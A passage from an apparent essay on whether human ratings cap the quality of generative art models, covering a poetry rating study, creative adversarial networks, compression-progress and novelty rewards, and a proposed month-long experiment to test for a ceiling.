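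The clearest sign that lay ratings can favour worse work comes from poetry. Chen and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Porter and Machery in which 230 people rated ten poems without knowing who wrote them. Five poems by ChatGPT 3.5 averaged 5.30 out of 7, and five by human poets, including Shakespeare and Dickinson, averaged 4.18. Most critics would surely rank the human poems higher. If they are right, training on these ratings would teach a poetry generator to write worse poems. The human poems may have scored lower because they are harder to read, and a second reading might raise their ratings. Pictures are rarely as hard to understand as Chaucer's English, so the gap could be smaller for them.

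### Rewards that need no raters

If raters do limit the generator, developers might try to avoid that limit with a reward that doesn't depend on approval. In 2017, Ahmed Elgammal and colleagues introduced creative adversarial networks, a variant of the GAN that rewards novelty of style. The discriminator learns to tell paintings from generated images and to classify paintings by style. The generator earns reward when the discriminator classifies its image as art but can't classify its style. The style part of the reward is highest when the discriminator gives every style the same probability.

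This pushes the generator away from established styles without anyone having to like the result. It would also work against a user who asked for an Impressionist road, because a recognisably Impressionist picture would lose reward. In Elgammal and colleagues' tests, people took the images for human work about half the time, more often than they did for a set of paintings from the 2016 Art Basel fair. This is weaker evidence of value than it seems, because an image can pass for human work without being good. As in any GAN, people still chose the real examples used in training.

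Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a reward for progress in compression. An observer stores what it has seen, $h$, as briefly as it can. When it discovers a new regularity, it can store the same data in fewer bits, and the saving is the reward:

$$r = C_{\text{old}}(h) - C_{\text{new}}(h)$$

Here $C$ is the number of bits the observer needs to encode the pictures, measured before and after learning. Static gives no reward because it can't be compressed before or after learning, and a blank canvas gives none because there is nothing left to learn. If a set of pictures takes 1,000,000 bits at first and 700,000 once the observer has worked out how the painter builds up light, the reward is 300,000 bits.

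The formula helps explain why a puzzling picture can become absorbing and a familiar one dull. But the reward depends on who is learning. A network trained on a billion images might have nothing to learn from D, while a viewer new to Impressionism has a great deal to learn from it. The network might also be rewarded for learning a regularity in the pixels that no person would notice. To reward what a viewer would find interesting, the program would need a model of that viewer, and building one would again require human data.

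Rewarding novelty alone has a similar problem. Woolley and Stanley describe earlier experiments in which programs that sought only new behaviour solved deceptive mazes more often than programs rewarded for getting closer to the exit. In a maze, anyone can check whether a new behaviour was useful by seeing whether it led to the exit. Pictures have no such check, and nearly every sample of static is new. Even a more sensible measure, such as the spread of captions, can give a high score to a collection that contains noise. In the repeat of Picbreeder, the version with 1,000 personalities had the widest spread, slightly wider than the human collection, but 10% to 20% of its images were noisy patterns nearly absent from the other versions. Novelty could still supplement ratings by producing unusual pictures for people to choose from.

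### An experiment that would show a ceiling

To find a ceiling, researchers would need a measure of success other than the raters' own choices, such as whether people still enjoy a picture after a month on the wall. They could train two copies of the same base model, one on choices made in ten seconds and the other on choices made after a month with both pictures. Collecting new ratings in each round would keep the reward models' errors from building up. Other people would then hang the two copies' pictures at home for a month. It would be a sign of a ceiling if the copy trained on quick choices stopped improving on this test, however many quick choices it got, while the other copy kept improving.

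Another possible cause of that result is that the first copy never produced the better pictures, so the quick raters had no chance to choose them. To check, the researchers could show the quick raters the first copy's best pictures alongside pictures that did well after a month. If the raters preferred the pictures that did well after a month, the problem would be that training hadn't found such pictures. If they consistently rejected them, their judgement would be the limit.

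The same design would work with experts in place of the month-long viewers, or with posters judged by ticket sales. Sales would be the closest test of Silver and Sutton's claim, because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of which judges are qualified.
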